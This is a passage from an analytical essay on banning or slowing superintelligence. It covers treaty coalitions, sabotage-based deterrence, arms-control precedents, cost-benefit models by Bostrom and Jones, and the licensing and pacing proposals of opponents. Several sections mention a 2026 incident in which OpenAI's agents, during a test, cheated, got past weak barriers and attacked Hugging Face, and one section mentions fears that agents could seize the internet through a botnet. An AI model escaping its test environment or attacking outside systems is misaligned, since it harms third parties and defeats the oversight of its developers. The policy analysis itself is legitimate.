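Browne's plan starts with a British ban and adds other countries, so it could begin before the United States or China agreed. In his article for RUSI, he argues that Britain is well placed to lead because it held the first AI safety summit and founded the first AI safety institute. A British ban would also have some direct effect because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, though Google could move the work elsewhere.

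A coalition of smaller states would have more power if it included those that supply the chip industry. The Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea could in principle refuse to supply any country that stayed out. "Chips for Peace", a proposal named after President Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace programme, combines such a refusal with domestic regulation and a promise to share the benefits of AI. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews this plan and many others. However, Taiwan and South Korea depend on American military protection, so they would take a serious risk by cutting off American companies.

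Hatz also reports the criticism that all such clubs can deepen the divide between countries with advanced technology and those without it. Existing agreements already leave out most of the world. Chesterman cites a United Nations review of prominent international efforts to govern AI, which found that seven rich countries belonged to all of them and more than a hundred belonged to none.

Earlier coalitions to ban weapons have had mixed results. In 2017, 122 states voted for a treaty banning nuclear weapons, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it. The 1997 treaty against landmines did better. Most of the world's countries joined and many destroyed their stocks, although the United States, Russia and China stayed out. In 2025, during the war in Ukraine, five European members that border Russia announced they were leaving. A coalition can make a practice disreputable, but the most advanced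 AI projects are in the countries least likely to join.

### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

States might also deter each other from building superintelligence without a treaty. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. Wang now runs Meta's Superintelligence Labs, and Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google. Under MAIM, any state that tried to build superintelligence would expect its rivals to wreck the project, first by covert sabotage, then by open cyberattack and, as a last resort, by bombing data centres. No state would try, because an attempt would probably fail and might start a war. The three writers compare this to nuclear deterrence and deny that they are advocating attacks, because they think states already have the means and the motive to carry them out.

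*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) points out that the threat works only if each side can see what the other is building and can sabotage it. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) warn that better surveillance could make covert sabotage impossible and stronger digital defences could block cyberattacks. That would leave only the threat of missile strikes, a situation they consider dangerously unstable.

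MAIM also differs from nuclear deterrence in timing. Nuclear states threaten to retaliate after an attack, which everyone would notice. Under MAIM, a state has to act before its rival finishes building superintelligence, with incomplete intelligence and no agreed definition of what it is trying to prevent. It could start a conflict over an ordinary AI system or act too late to stop its rival.

Past sabotage offers limited reassurance about the risk of retaliation. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* cites American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear programme and American ones on North Korea's, but neither target could do as much damage in return as China or the United States could. Katzke and Futerman report that in one war game about an AI race, the countries that were behind regularly resorted to direct military conflict. A treaty would at least let governments agree in advance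 what counts as a violation.

### What earlier prohibitions achieved

Governments have banned dangerous technologies before. The four examples below differ in their checks for cheating and in how much a cheater could gain.

| Prohibition | What it forbids | How anyone checks | Who broke it | Incentive to cheat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (in force 1970) | Nuclear weapons, for all members except five | International inspectors monitor nuclear material | Iraq, Libya and North Korea, among others | Strong for states that fear attack |
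| Biological Weapons Convention (1975) | Developing, making or stockpiling biological weapons | No inspectorate | The Soviet Union, on a huge scale | Moderate; the weapons are hard to control |
| Chemical Weapons Convention (1997) | Making, stockpiling or using chemical weapons | Declarations and routine inspections | Syria; several governments also accuse Russia | Moderate; modern armies can protect themselves |
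| Limits on human reproductive cloning | Creating a cloned baby, in many countries but not all | National regulators | No confirmed case | Weak |

The nuclear non-proliferation treaty is the usual model for an international agreement on AI. Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Several of them focus on the failed Baruch Plan of 1946, which would have given an international organisation control of uranium and a monopoly on all dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. One of the works argues that the later non-proliferation treaty became possible only once both superpowers were vulnerable to each other's weapons and wanted to stop other countries from getting them.

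China could have a similar objection to a ban on superintelligence. The draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute would give China the same veto as the United States, but it would also freeze AI while American companies had the best models. The nuclear treaty was easier for the great powers to accept because it let them keep their weapons. A ban on superintelligence would restrict the leaders as much as everyone else, though none would have to give up a weapon they already had.

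Afina and Lewis (2023), in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, argue that AI and nuclear technology are too different for the comparison to be useful. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* similarly objects that AI is a general-purpose technology, which is a good reason not to regulate all AI like uranium. But RWTH Aachen's *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* points out that governments also had to negotiate the line between peaceful and dangerous uses of nuclear technology. They chose the safeguards that enough states would accept, which were not always the most reliable.

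Katzke and Futerman think that superintelligence would be easier to control by treaty than AI in general. Arms control works best when inspectors can distinguish the forbidden technology from civilian technology without seeing other military secrets. Ordinary AI doesn't meet this condition because armies and businesses use much the same systems. A superintelligence project would be easier to distinguish, as long as it needed enormous data centres. Also, no economy depends on superintelligence yet.

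The Chemical Weapons Convention shows what inspections can achieve. By July 2023, its members had destroyed all the stocks they had declared, about 72,000 tonnes. But Syria kept using chemical weapons after joining in 2013, according to the convention's investigators, and in the treaty's first 25 years no member used its right to demand a surprise inspection of another. A few violations did not ruin the convention because a small stock of nerve agent does not let one country dominate the rest, whereas a single hidden superintelligence might.

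Governments could not even agree on a treaty against human cloning. In 2005 the United Nations General Assembly instead adopted a non-binding declaration against it by 84 votes to 34, after countries disagreed over whether to allow the cloning of embryos for medical research. Many countries have banned reproductive cloning in their own laws, but the United States has no federal ban. No one has credibly claimed to have cloned a baby. The restraint is easy to explain, since cloning offers no military advantage and animal experiments produced many deaths and deformities. Governments would have as little reason to want superintelligence if they were convinced they could not control it.

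The Biological Weapons Convention is the most worrying precedent. The Soviet Union helped to found it, then secretly expanded its biological weapons programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed the deaths on contaminated meat. Western governments learned the programme's true size only when senior scientists defected a decade later. The United States, by contrast, had already given up its biological weapons, partly because its nuclear arsenal made them unnecessary.

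One of the defectors, Ken Alibek, had been the programme's deputy head. He later said he had believed the Americans were cheating too, until he toured their former weapons sites in 1991. If other Soviet officials believed the same, mistrust partly drove the programme, and the convention had no inspectors who could have shown them they were wrong.

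## What would a ban cost?

Even a ban that every country obeyed would have an opportunity cost, the economists' term for the benefits people give up when they make a choice. Superintelligence might cure diseases, end poverty and protect people from other dangers. If so, each year without it would mean deaths that it could have prevented.

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* did much to publicise the danger, has since worked out this objection in detail. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a risky operation. Surgery might kill the patient immediately, but without it the disease will. Yudkowsky and Soares warn that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence, and Bostrom answers that everyone will die without it too. About 170,000 people die every day from disease,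 ageing and other causes.

### Building now or never

Bostrom begins with a choice between building superintelligence immediately and never building it. He assumes that people now alive have 40 years left on average. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country has about a 0.07% chance of dying in any given year, and a person who kept that level of risk for life could expect about 1,400 more years. If superintelligence could do this for everyone, but had a probability x of killing everyone first, building it would raise average life expectancy when

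(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below about 97%. If success added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33%.

The 97% figure depends on treating 1,400 years as 35 times as valuable as 40. Bostrom concedes that few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining years or killed them immediately. The same arithmetic would also justify killing 97% of people today so that the other 3% could live for 1,400 years, since 3% of 1,400 is 42, more than the original 40. Valuing distant years less, with a discount of 3% a year, lowers the limit given by Bostrom's formula to about 44%.

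### A sum for people now alive

Most supporters of a conditional ban want to delay superintelligence until it is safer. Suppose that a share d of people die each year, that building superintelligence now has a probability p1 of killing everyone, and that building it after T years has a probability p2. If success would save everyone then living, delay saves more of the people alive today when

(1 − dT)(1 − p2) > 1 − p1

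The left side is the share of people who survive both the wait and the launch. Bostrom's 170,000 deaths a day come to about 62 million a year, or roughly 0.75% of the world's population, so 7.5% of people would die during a ten-year delay, before they could be rescued. If p1 is 10%, then p2 must fall below 1 − 0.9/0.925, or about 2.7%, which means ten years of safety research would have to remove nearly three-quarters of the danger.

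| Risk if built now | Risk must fall below this after 1 year | After 10 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.3% | Delay never pays | Delay never pays |
| 10% | 9.3% | 2.7% | Delay never pays |
| 25% | 24.4% | 18.9% | 11.8% |
| 50% | 49.6% | 45.9% | 41.2% |

If the starting risk is 10%, a delay of more than about 13 years would not be worthwhile, even if it removed all the danger. At 50%, a modest improvement in safety would justify waiting for decades. Experts' estimates of the risk range from well under 1% to near certainty, so people who accept the same calculation can reach opposite conclusions.

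The sum assumes that developers could build superintelligence today. If they could not, a ban would do no harm until they could. The sum also leaves out people not yet born, and wars and pandemics that superintelligence might prevent. It counts the death of a 90-year-old during the delay as at least as great a loss as the death of a child in a catastrophe, which is reasonable only if success would give both of them centuries of healthy life.

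A smaller benefit makes waiting more attractive. Suppose that success would add 20 years to an average remaining life of 40. Building now, at a 10% risk, gives each person 0.9 × 60 = 54 years on average. With a ten-year delay, 7.5% of people would miss the extra 20 years, an average loss of 1.5 years per person. Waiting therefore gives about 58.5 × (1 − p2) years, where p2 is the risk after the delay. Waiting is better if p2 is below about 7.7%, instead of 2.7%.

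### How long to wait

Bostrom also calculates the best launch date, defined as the one that gives people now alive the most years of life in total. In this model, safety research cuts the risk by a fixed percentage each year. The table shows some of his results with no discount for distant years.

| Yearly cut in risk | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% |
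|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No delay | No delay | No delay | No delay |
| 1% | No delay | No delay | No delay | 14.3 years |
| 10% | No delay | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |

A long delay makes sense only if the starting risk is high and research reduces it moderately. If research makes no difference to the risk, waiting only leads to more deaths, and if it makes a large difference, a few years are enough.

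These delays are probably too short, because Bostrom assumes that 2.5% of people die each year. He chose that rate to match an average remaining life of 40 years, but for today's population it gives about 200 million deaths in the first year, more than three times what his own figure for daily deaths implies. The actual death rate starts low and rises as people age.

The difference matters a great deal. Bostrom's formula for the best delay is

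t = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) ÷ (m₀ − m₁)]

where p₀ is the starting risk, r is the rate at which research reduces it, and m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. With a starting risk of 20% and a yearly cut of 10%, his death rate gives a delay of eight months. The actual rate of 0.75% gives about 11 years. That is slightly too long, because today's population would die at a higher rate as it aged, but it is far closer to what supporters of a conditional ban want.

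In Bostrom's more elaborate models, the best strategy is usually to move quickly to a system capable of AGI, then pause for between a few months and a few years at the end of development. He expects safety research to progress fastest once such a system exists, because researchers could then study it and use it to help them. The best pause is usually short because these gains slow down. In his examples, the risk falls at a yearly rate of 70% for the first few months and 25% for the following year, and then much more slowly.

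This advice assumes that an advanced system is harmless until its developer decides to release it, but the attack on Hugging Face happened during a test. If a much more capable system could escape the same way, the months of study Bostrom wants to use for safety work might be the most dangerous. Bostrom also invented the model's rates of progress as an illustration, and nobody knows whether research would speed up as he expects.

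### If future generations count

All these results come from a person-affecting view, which considers only the interests of people who already exist. Bostrom reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Astronomical Waste* (2003), which also counted people who could exist in the future. The paper estimated that humanity could eventually settle the stars of our galactic supercluster, and that every second of delay forfeits more than ten trillion possible lives. Avoiding extinction still matters more than speed, because extinction would forfeit all of those lives and galaxies last for billions of years. If the future lasts a billion years, adding one percentage point of extinction risk loses as much, on average, as a delay of ten million years.

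On this view, even a tiny improvement in safety would justify a ten-year ban. But future people could count for much less and still change the answer. Suppose that everyone yet to be born matters, in total, as much as everyone now alive, and that a ten-year delay would not reduce the number of future people. With a starting risk of 10%, the delay would be worthwhile if p2 fell below 6.5%. If future people together mattered nine times as much as those now alive, a fall to 9.3% would be enough.

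Other threats to humanity's survival make waiting more dangerous. McAleese (2022) argues in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* that a delay gives researchers more time to make AI safe but leaves the world exposed for longer to dangers such as engineered diseases, which superintelligence might help to prevent. Delay therefore reduces the total risk only if AI is a large enough part of it. If other causes had a 0.1% chance of ending humanity each year, a ten-year delay would have to cut the risk from AI from 10% to about 9.1% just to keep the total risk the same. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) was surprised by how easily it could be rational for humanity to accept a risk of a few percent under similar assumptions. Selfish developers trying to save their own lives would accept an even higher risk.

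In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström criticises Bostrom for setting future generations aside in the 2026 paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He adds that most people would refuse to accept a large risk of extinction in return for a thousand-year life, and that Bostrom never mentions asking for their consent. In the online discussion of the paper, another critic objected that the same reasoning would have led earlier generations to gamble everything on a slim chance of immortality. Bostrom replied that he was working out what one moral view implies and would not argue that the view is correct. He also pointed out that governments spend far more on their present citizens than on people who might live thousands of years from now.

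Both replies are fair, but they limit what the 2026 paper can prove. Someone who cares at all about humanity's survival, and not only about the deaths of people now alive, should accept less risk than the paper recommends.

### Wealth against survival

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones examines how much risk people should accept in return for faster economic growth. He assumes that advanced AI would raise growth to 10% a year, about five times the long-run American rate, with a 1% chance of ending humanity for each year of use. He says he made up these risk figures to illustrate the trade-off.

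The rule in his model is to keep using the AI as long as

δ × v ≤ g

Here δ is the yearly risk of extinction, g is the growth rate, and v is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. Americans value a year of life at about $250,000 and consume about $40,000 a year, so v is roughly 6. One more year of AI has an expected cost of 6% of a year's consumption and a gain of 10%, so it is worth having. As people grow richer, v rises because they have more to live for and need extra money less. They should stop AI when v reaches 10, because the expected cost then equals the gain.

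How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra consumption becomes less valuable to people as they consume more, which economists measure with a number called γ (gamma). At γ = 1, each doubling of a person's consumption adds the same amount to their wellbeing. At higher values, each doubling adds less than the one before.

| γ | Years of using AI | Rise in consumption | Total risk of extinction |
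|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 57% | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 27% | 2% |

A small change in the assumed danger can reverse the result. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, the first year costs 12% of consumption, more than the 10% gain, so people should not use the AI at all. With γ at 2 or more, even infinite wealth would not justify a large risk, because money can make people only so much better off.

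Longer life is the exception, because it offsets the risk of death directly. In slides from a later talk, Jones (2025) calculates that even people with γ = 3 should accept a 25% risk of extinction if AI would halve death rates. To someone concerned only with staying alive, death from cancer is as bad as death from AI. The case for accepting a high risk therefore depends far more on medicine than on wealth, at least in rich countries. Extra income is worth more to the poor, so Jones and Bostrom think they have more reason to accept the risk. Bostrom says the same of people who are old or ill.

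In Jones's basic model, a pause cannot make AI safer. Houlden (2024) added that possibility in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*. A year later he found an error in his code, and in the corrected version pausing was the best choice in some cases.

### Why permanence costs more

A conditional ban postpones the benefits of superintelligence, while a permanent one gives them up. If we count only people now alive, a long enough delay has the same effect as a permanent ban, because they would all die before the launch, however safe it had become. Bostrom's comparison between launching now and never launching then applies. If success would bring 1,400-year lives and every year counts equally, a permanent ban is better only if the risk of failure exceeds 97%. If success would add 20 years, the threshold is still 33%.

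The interests of future generations are easier to cite in defense of a conditional ban than a permanent one. *Astronomical Waste* defines an existential risk as one that could destroy intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically limit its potential. A ban that denied every later generation the benefits of safe superintelligence could itself fit that definition. Supporters of such a ban have to argue that superintelligence will never be safe enough, that humanity can flourish without it, or that people should not want what it offers.

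If researchers solved alignment, American voters could demand the repeal of the Sanders–Casar ban, so its cost depends on how quickly Congress would respond. A worldwide treaty would be harder to undo, because several governments would have to agree. According to Bostrom, even Yudkowsky and Soares, who propose a treaty with no end date, seem to want humanity to build superintelligence eventually.

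Conditional bans could also last too long. Bostrom compares launching superintelligence to getting into cold water, which a swimmer can keep putting off for one more minute. The people in charge might always be healthy enough to prefer waiting another few decades, even as others died. Competition normally prevents such delays, but a strictly enforced worldwide ban would remove that competition.

### Could specialised AI deliver the benefits?

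Supporters of a ban reply that specialised AI can provide most of the benefits without the danger. A program that only predicts the shapes of proteins cannot plan an escape. If such programs could cure the main diseases, the world would give up much less by banning superintelligence.

The best evidence comes from biology. In 2020, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 learned to predict a protein's shape from its chemical sequence, a problem biologists had worked on for fifty years. DeepMind has since published more than 200 million predicted structures, and two of the system's creators shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. In 2025, Insilico Medicine reported promising results from a trial of rentosertib, a drug it had designed with specialised AI tools to treat a fatal lung disease. The trial had only 71 patients, so larger trials are needed to confirm the benefit.

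General models have been catching up with specialised ones in mathematics. In 2024, two DeepMind systems built for mathematics reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. A year later, general language models from OpenAI and DeepMind reached gold. Levent Alpöge used a general model for his unverified proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

Specialised systems do best where scientists have a well-defined problem and plenty of data. General models have an advantage when the work involves connecting ideas from different fields or deciding what to investigate. Research on ageing probably needs both, though there is no evidence yet that either can greatly extend human life.

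A legal line between specialised and general AI would be easy to apply to a weather model or a chatbot, but difficult to apply to systems in between. DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, from 2025, uses general language models to propose computer programs and a specialised automatic checker to test them. It found a way to multiply certain small grids of numbers with 48 multiplications instead of 49. A medical assistant made by retraining a general model would raise a similar problem, because it could keep most of the original model's other abilities.

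A compute threshold would not reliably separate the systems a ban targets from useful scientific models. Training AlphaFold 2 took well under a hundredth of the 10²⁴ operations that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty would allow, but training ESM3, a protein model from 2024, took slightly more than the limit. Officials deciding whether to exempt such a model would have to consider its purpose as well as its training compute, since a model that designs medicines might also design poisons.

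But a ban on superintelligence may not need this line. Under the *Statement on Superintelligence*, companies could keep using and improving general models that fell short of superintelligence. People would then give up only the benefits that superintelligence would add to those of the AI that remained legal. They would give up much more under a pause on advanced AI or a low compute limit.

Good medical progress without superintelligence would also make a long delay easier to justify. Bostrom imagines that people expect deaths from ageing to fall by 90% within five years. Waiting 50 years for a safer launch would then lead to fewer deaths than waiting ten years does now. He doubts that AI will reduce death rates so quickly, because new medicines need long trials and then take years to reach patients around the world.

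### Lost investment and weaker defences

Investors who are funding superintelligence in advance would bear the most visible cost. Society would lose less than they would, because companies could still sell existing AI and investors could put new money into other industries. A pause that stopped companies from updating their products would do more immediate damage. Bostrom warns that a pause could cause a recession, and that people who stop expecting growth may fight harder over what already exists.

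A large economic loss could be worth accepting if it reduced the risk enough. American officials value a life at about $10 million, which implies that avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's economic output per head. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, finds that spending at least 1% of national output a year on reducing the risk is justified in most of the cases he considers, even if future generations count for nothing. In an earlier draft, Jones notes that the United States gave up about 4% of its output during the Covid-19 pandemic to address a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. This supports spending heavily on safety, but putting the money into research might reduce the risk more than giving up the industry's growth through a ban.

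A ban could also leave people less able to defend themselves against AI that already exists. Criminals would keep their copies of downloadable models, while companies might have to stop developing tools to find and repair weaknesses in their networks. The risk is greatest under rules such as ControlAI's, which would restrict autonomous hacking even for defence. A narrower ban would let defenders use any AI short of superintelligence. That should be enough against criminals who have nothing better, but it would not be enough against a secret superintelligence project.

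Bostrom fears that an exemption for national security would move the most advanced work from companies to armies, with less public scrutiny and more emphasis on weapons.

### A sudden jump after a ban

If a ban collapsed, AI could then advance much faster than it would have without the ban. Researchers call the unused capacity that builds up during a ban an overhang. Suppose that developers stop training larger models for ten years, while chips improve by 30% a year and training methods by 50%. The same budget would then pay for 1.3¹⁰ × 1.5¹⁰, or nearly 800 times, as much effective training. Epoch AI estimates that training compute grew 25-fold from GPT-4 to Grok 4, over more than two years. The first company to resume after a ban could attempt a far larger increase at once.

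Developers would have no experience with the intermediate models, and society would have had no chance to adapt to them. Bostrom and McAleese both say this is one way a delay could increase the danger. In Bostrom's worst case, a ban lasts until ordinary computers are powerful enough to run superintelligence, and then nobody can enforce it.

The limits on chip production and research in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft would make the overhang much smaller if they worked. But a government that removed them to protect free speech or its chip industry would make the eventual jump larger.

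Another way to limit the jump if a ban collapses is to let companies keep developing AI that stays clearly short of superintelligence. Researchers could also learn from each new generation of models. But the world would be close to superintelligence throughout the ban, so a country that decided to cheat would not have far to go.

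## What do opponents propose instead?

Few opponents of a ban want to leave AI companies entirely alone. Dean Ball, who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, would rely on lawsuits first and let safety standards develop from experience. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants laws that slow development, and OpenAI has suggested a limit on AI's abilities that rises over time. Ball also makes the most developed objection to the *Statement on Superintelligence*, arguing that nobody could meet its conditions for lifting the ban without breaking the ban.

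### Building it to test it

Ball explained this objection in a debate with Max Tegmark in late 2025, published as The Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence*. He expected that officials would in practice allow the next generation of models and forbid the one after. Scientists would then have to find out whether the forbidden system could be made safe, which Ball thinks would require building at least large parts of it and studying them in a confined setting. Because the ban would stop everyone else, the specially approved group doing this work would have a monopoly on the technology, "perhaps a global governmental cartel". If no group were approved, nobody could gather the evidence needed to lift the ban, so it would never end.

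Ball and Nate Soares both think that tests on weaker systems cannot settle the matter. Ball concludes that there is no workable way to lift the ban, while Soares concludes that nobody should build superintelligence.

The replies that thezvi collected challenge Ball's two outcomes. Simeon, a commentator, argued that societies often ban unsafe technologies without putting one body in charge of them, and that developers can prove a system safe before they build it. thezvi doubts anyone could prove a superintelligence safe, but thinks developers could be required to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. He also complains that Ball offers only two options, building superintelligence as soon as possible or giving a global organisation unchecked power. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, assumed the drafters had added the conditions as a compromise to attract people like Ball.

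Ball's objection is strongest against a demand for complete proof. Researchers could gather partial evidence from the models that a ban would leave legal, and officials could raise the limit gradually. That would only postpone the problem, because someone would still have to move from a system that people can control to one that might overpower them. The draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute avoids an official monopoly by forbidding governments to build superintelligence too, but its ban could last for decades.

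### Who would lift the ban?

Before a conditional ban could end, someone would have to judge whether scientists agreed and the public consented. A survey of AI researchers would include many employees of the companies that want permission to build superintelligence, but leaving them out would exclude some of the people who know the systems best. An international panel like the one that assesses climate science could review the evidence, though governments would argue over who sits on it.

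They would also have to decide how broad the consensus must be. The AI experts in the 2022 forecasting tournament still disagreed widely about the risk after months of discussion. A small minority could keep the ban in place indefinitely if nine in ten experts had to agree, but if a bare majority were enough, the ban could end while nearly half still expected a disaster.

Public buy-in is no easier to measure. A poll, a referendum and a vote in parliament could produce different results, and a majority in the United States could not consent for people in India. One reader of thezvi's post asked whether any technology, from fire to mobile phones, had ever met both conditions. Few have had to, because inventors seldom need the public's permission in advance.

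Tegmark defends the vague wording by pointing out that reformers demanded an end to child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball replies that child labour was much easier to legislate against. The comparison is also incomplete, because legislators could define child labour later but did not have to decide when to allow it again.

In the debate, Tegmark described a more practical version of the policy, in which independent experts with no money at stake would weigh a system's benefits against its harms, as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does with medicines. Such a panel could reach decisions without a broad consensus among scientists or the public's approval. His version is therefore easier to satisfy than the Statement his institute published.

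### Lawsuits first, standards later

Ball prefers what he calls the usual American sequence, in which companies release a technology, people who are harmed sue, and standards emerge from experience over a decade or more. He accepted that the standards might come after superintelligence. In an interview with Wiblin, he said that government in a democracy is "sort of meant to be reactive", although he thinks some form of superintelligence is very likely within 20 years.

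In the meantime, he would regulate physical bottlenecks instead of AI models. An AI system might help someone design a virus, but that person still needs the genetic material. Governments can require the firms that make it to check orders for dangerous sequences.

Ball concedes that lawsuits cannot deal with the largest risks. If a model helped cause a pandemic that did $100 trillion of damage, the victims could bankrupt OpenAI and still recover only a small part of their losses, and if everyone died, nobody could sue. His position therefore depends on extinction being very unlikely. He put the probability at 0.01% during the debate, but later wrote that he had made the number up on the spot because he does not take such estimates seriously.

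He also suspected that no leading company would release a model that seemed able to overthrow the government. This reasoning does not cover the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, which happened while OpenAI was still testing the agents and had not decided to release anything. Liability law would have let Hugging Face claim compensation, but it could have prevented the attack only by making OpenAI more careful.

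Ball has changed his mind about regulation in response to new evidence. In 2024 he opposed SB 1047, a Californian bill on catastrophic risks from AI. Later that year OpenAI released o1, a model that reasoned through problems before answering. After seeing its much better results in biology and hacking, he concluded that some targeted regulation was necessary. He then supported a narrower Californian bill, SB 53.

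SB 53 is the main American example of mandatory transparency. It requires large developers to publish their safety policies and report serious incidents, and California's attorney general can seek fines of up to $1 million per violation. It had been in force for six months when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The law can help outsiders learn from an incident, but it gives nobody the power to stop a dangerous test. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi says that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with SB 53 and kept a separate policy of its own. He worries that any company could satisfy such a law on paper.

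### Licensing and safety cases

Under a licensing system, developers would need official permission to continue past a certain point. To get it, they would submit a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that the system is safe enough for its intended use. Tegmark thinks such a law would not have to define superintelligence. It would list unacceptable harms, such as teaching terrorists to make biological weapons or escaping human control, and require each company to show that its system would not cause them.

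He compared this with the regulation of thalidomide, a drug for morning sickness that caused severe birth defects, but wrongly said that it had harmed more than 100,000 American babies. The real history supports his argument better, because the FDA had refused to approve the drug and nearly all of its roughly 10,000 victims were born in other countries.

Ball objects that regulators check specific things about an aircraft, such as the alloy in a turbine blade, rather than asking its maker to prove that it will never crash. Nobody has an equivalent list of checks for a system that can do almost any mental task. He also expects political pressure to widen the regulator's job. Professions threatened by AI would ask the regulator to treat job losses as a harm, and could use the regulator to block changes that benefit everyone else.

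Tegmark's example of nuclear power shows how difficult a safety case for superintelligence would be. He says a company must calculate that the risk of a meltdown is below one in 10,000 years before it starts building a reactor. Engineers can estimate this risk from the failure rates of pumps, valves and other parts. Nobody can do a similar calculation for an AI system with unknown goals. A regulator who insisted on one would reject every application, and the licensing system would become a conditional ban.

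A more lenient regulator might approve something dangerous. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, quoted in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), argue that scientists cannot reliably predict what a model will be able to do. They fear companies would "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval".

Licensing could have prevented the July attack only if it had applied to tests inside the company. A licence for releasing products, like the one for medicines, would have come too late. A federal agency could enforce either kind of licence, but Congress would have to give it the power.

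### Amodei's plan to slow down

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down: AI systems had started to do much more of the work of building their successors, and the attack on Hugging Face had shown what misaligned agents could do together. He feared that within six to twelve months, a more capable group of agents could take over the whole internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers).

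He saw little point in the pause that campaigners proposed in 2023, because studying the models of that time to make later ones safe would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He now thinks an extra year or two would greatly reduce the danger, because current models can teach researchers a great deal.

His September plan begins with outside evaluators who work inside each company, as some bank supervisors do, with nearly the same access as employees. Anthropic immediately committed to this. Companies in democratic countries would also agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress. *Who gets to set AI's speed?* in The New Indian Express explains that they would need an exemption from competition law, which normally forbids such agreements between rivals. Governments would also seek agreements with China, starting with a ban on AI-assisted biological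 weapons and going as far as a full pause.

On 30 November 2026, Amodei proposed turning much of this into law. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) lists his five principles, which would apply to companies at or near the frontier.

| Principle | What the law would require |
|---|---|
| Risk assessment | An assessment before a company trains a new frontier model, uses it internally or releases it, and disclosure of serious incidents |
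| Testing and audits | Tests by the government or approved outsiders; officials could block training, internal use or release if the risk was unacceptable |
| Embedded evaluators | Access close to that of employees for independent evaluators |
| Waiting period | About 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model may help to improve the next generation; officials could extend this |
| Safety thresholds | Stricter safety and security standards as models become more capable; officials could block a model that failed them |

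This law would have applied to the tests that went wrong in July. Officials could have required stronger barriers before OpenAI started, and embedded evaluators might have noticed that the existing ones were weak. Once the test had begun, evaluators would have had very little time to intervene, because the agents were cheating within hours. The law would not have stopped OpenAI from building GPT-6 Astra if the model had met the standards.

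Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety non-profit, told TechCrunch that the waiting periods were too short. A simple calculation supports him. If research and training took no time, a 90-day wait would allow four rounds of self-improvement a year, and a 60-day wait would allow six. If each round doubled a model's research ability, that ability would grow 16-fold or 64-fold in a year. Training currently takes a long time, so the real figures would be lower. But the rule would limit only how often models improve, so officials would have to use their power to extend the wait if the improvements became too large.

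Supporters of a ban also doubt that companies would give up enough control. The Tribune's *Is Amodei's call for an AI pause self-serving* asks who would choose the evaluators and objects to an industry-run body setting the standards. According to thezvi, companies have already given evaluators less access than they promised, partly to protect trade secrets. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, agrees with many of Amodei's principles but thinks Anthropic's lobbying contradicts them.

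China's response is also uncertain. Amodei wants the United States to slow down while tighter export controls hold China back. The New Indian Express points out that in the model by Roussel and colleagues, a trailing country stops racing when it becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, and losing access to chips does not make it more afraid. Export controls could still slow China's progress, whatever its government wanted.

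### OpenAI's rising limit

A few hours after Amodei published his principles, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limits on "how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people". OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argues that even a perfectly aligned system might be beyond human control if people could not understand it. The limits would rise as safety methods improved and as people became more capable. Before passing each threshold, a company would have to show that its safeguards were good enough. For the first threshold, OpenAI suggests asking whether people can still monitor what the models are doing.

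OpenAI wants to base the thresholds mainly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text; lower is better. A model with a perplexity of ten is, on average, as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing between ten equally likely options.

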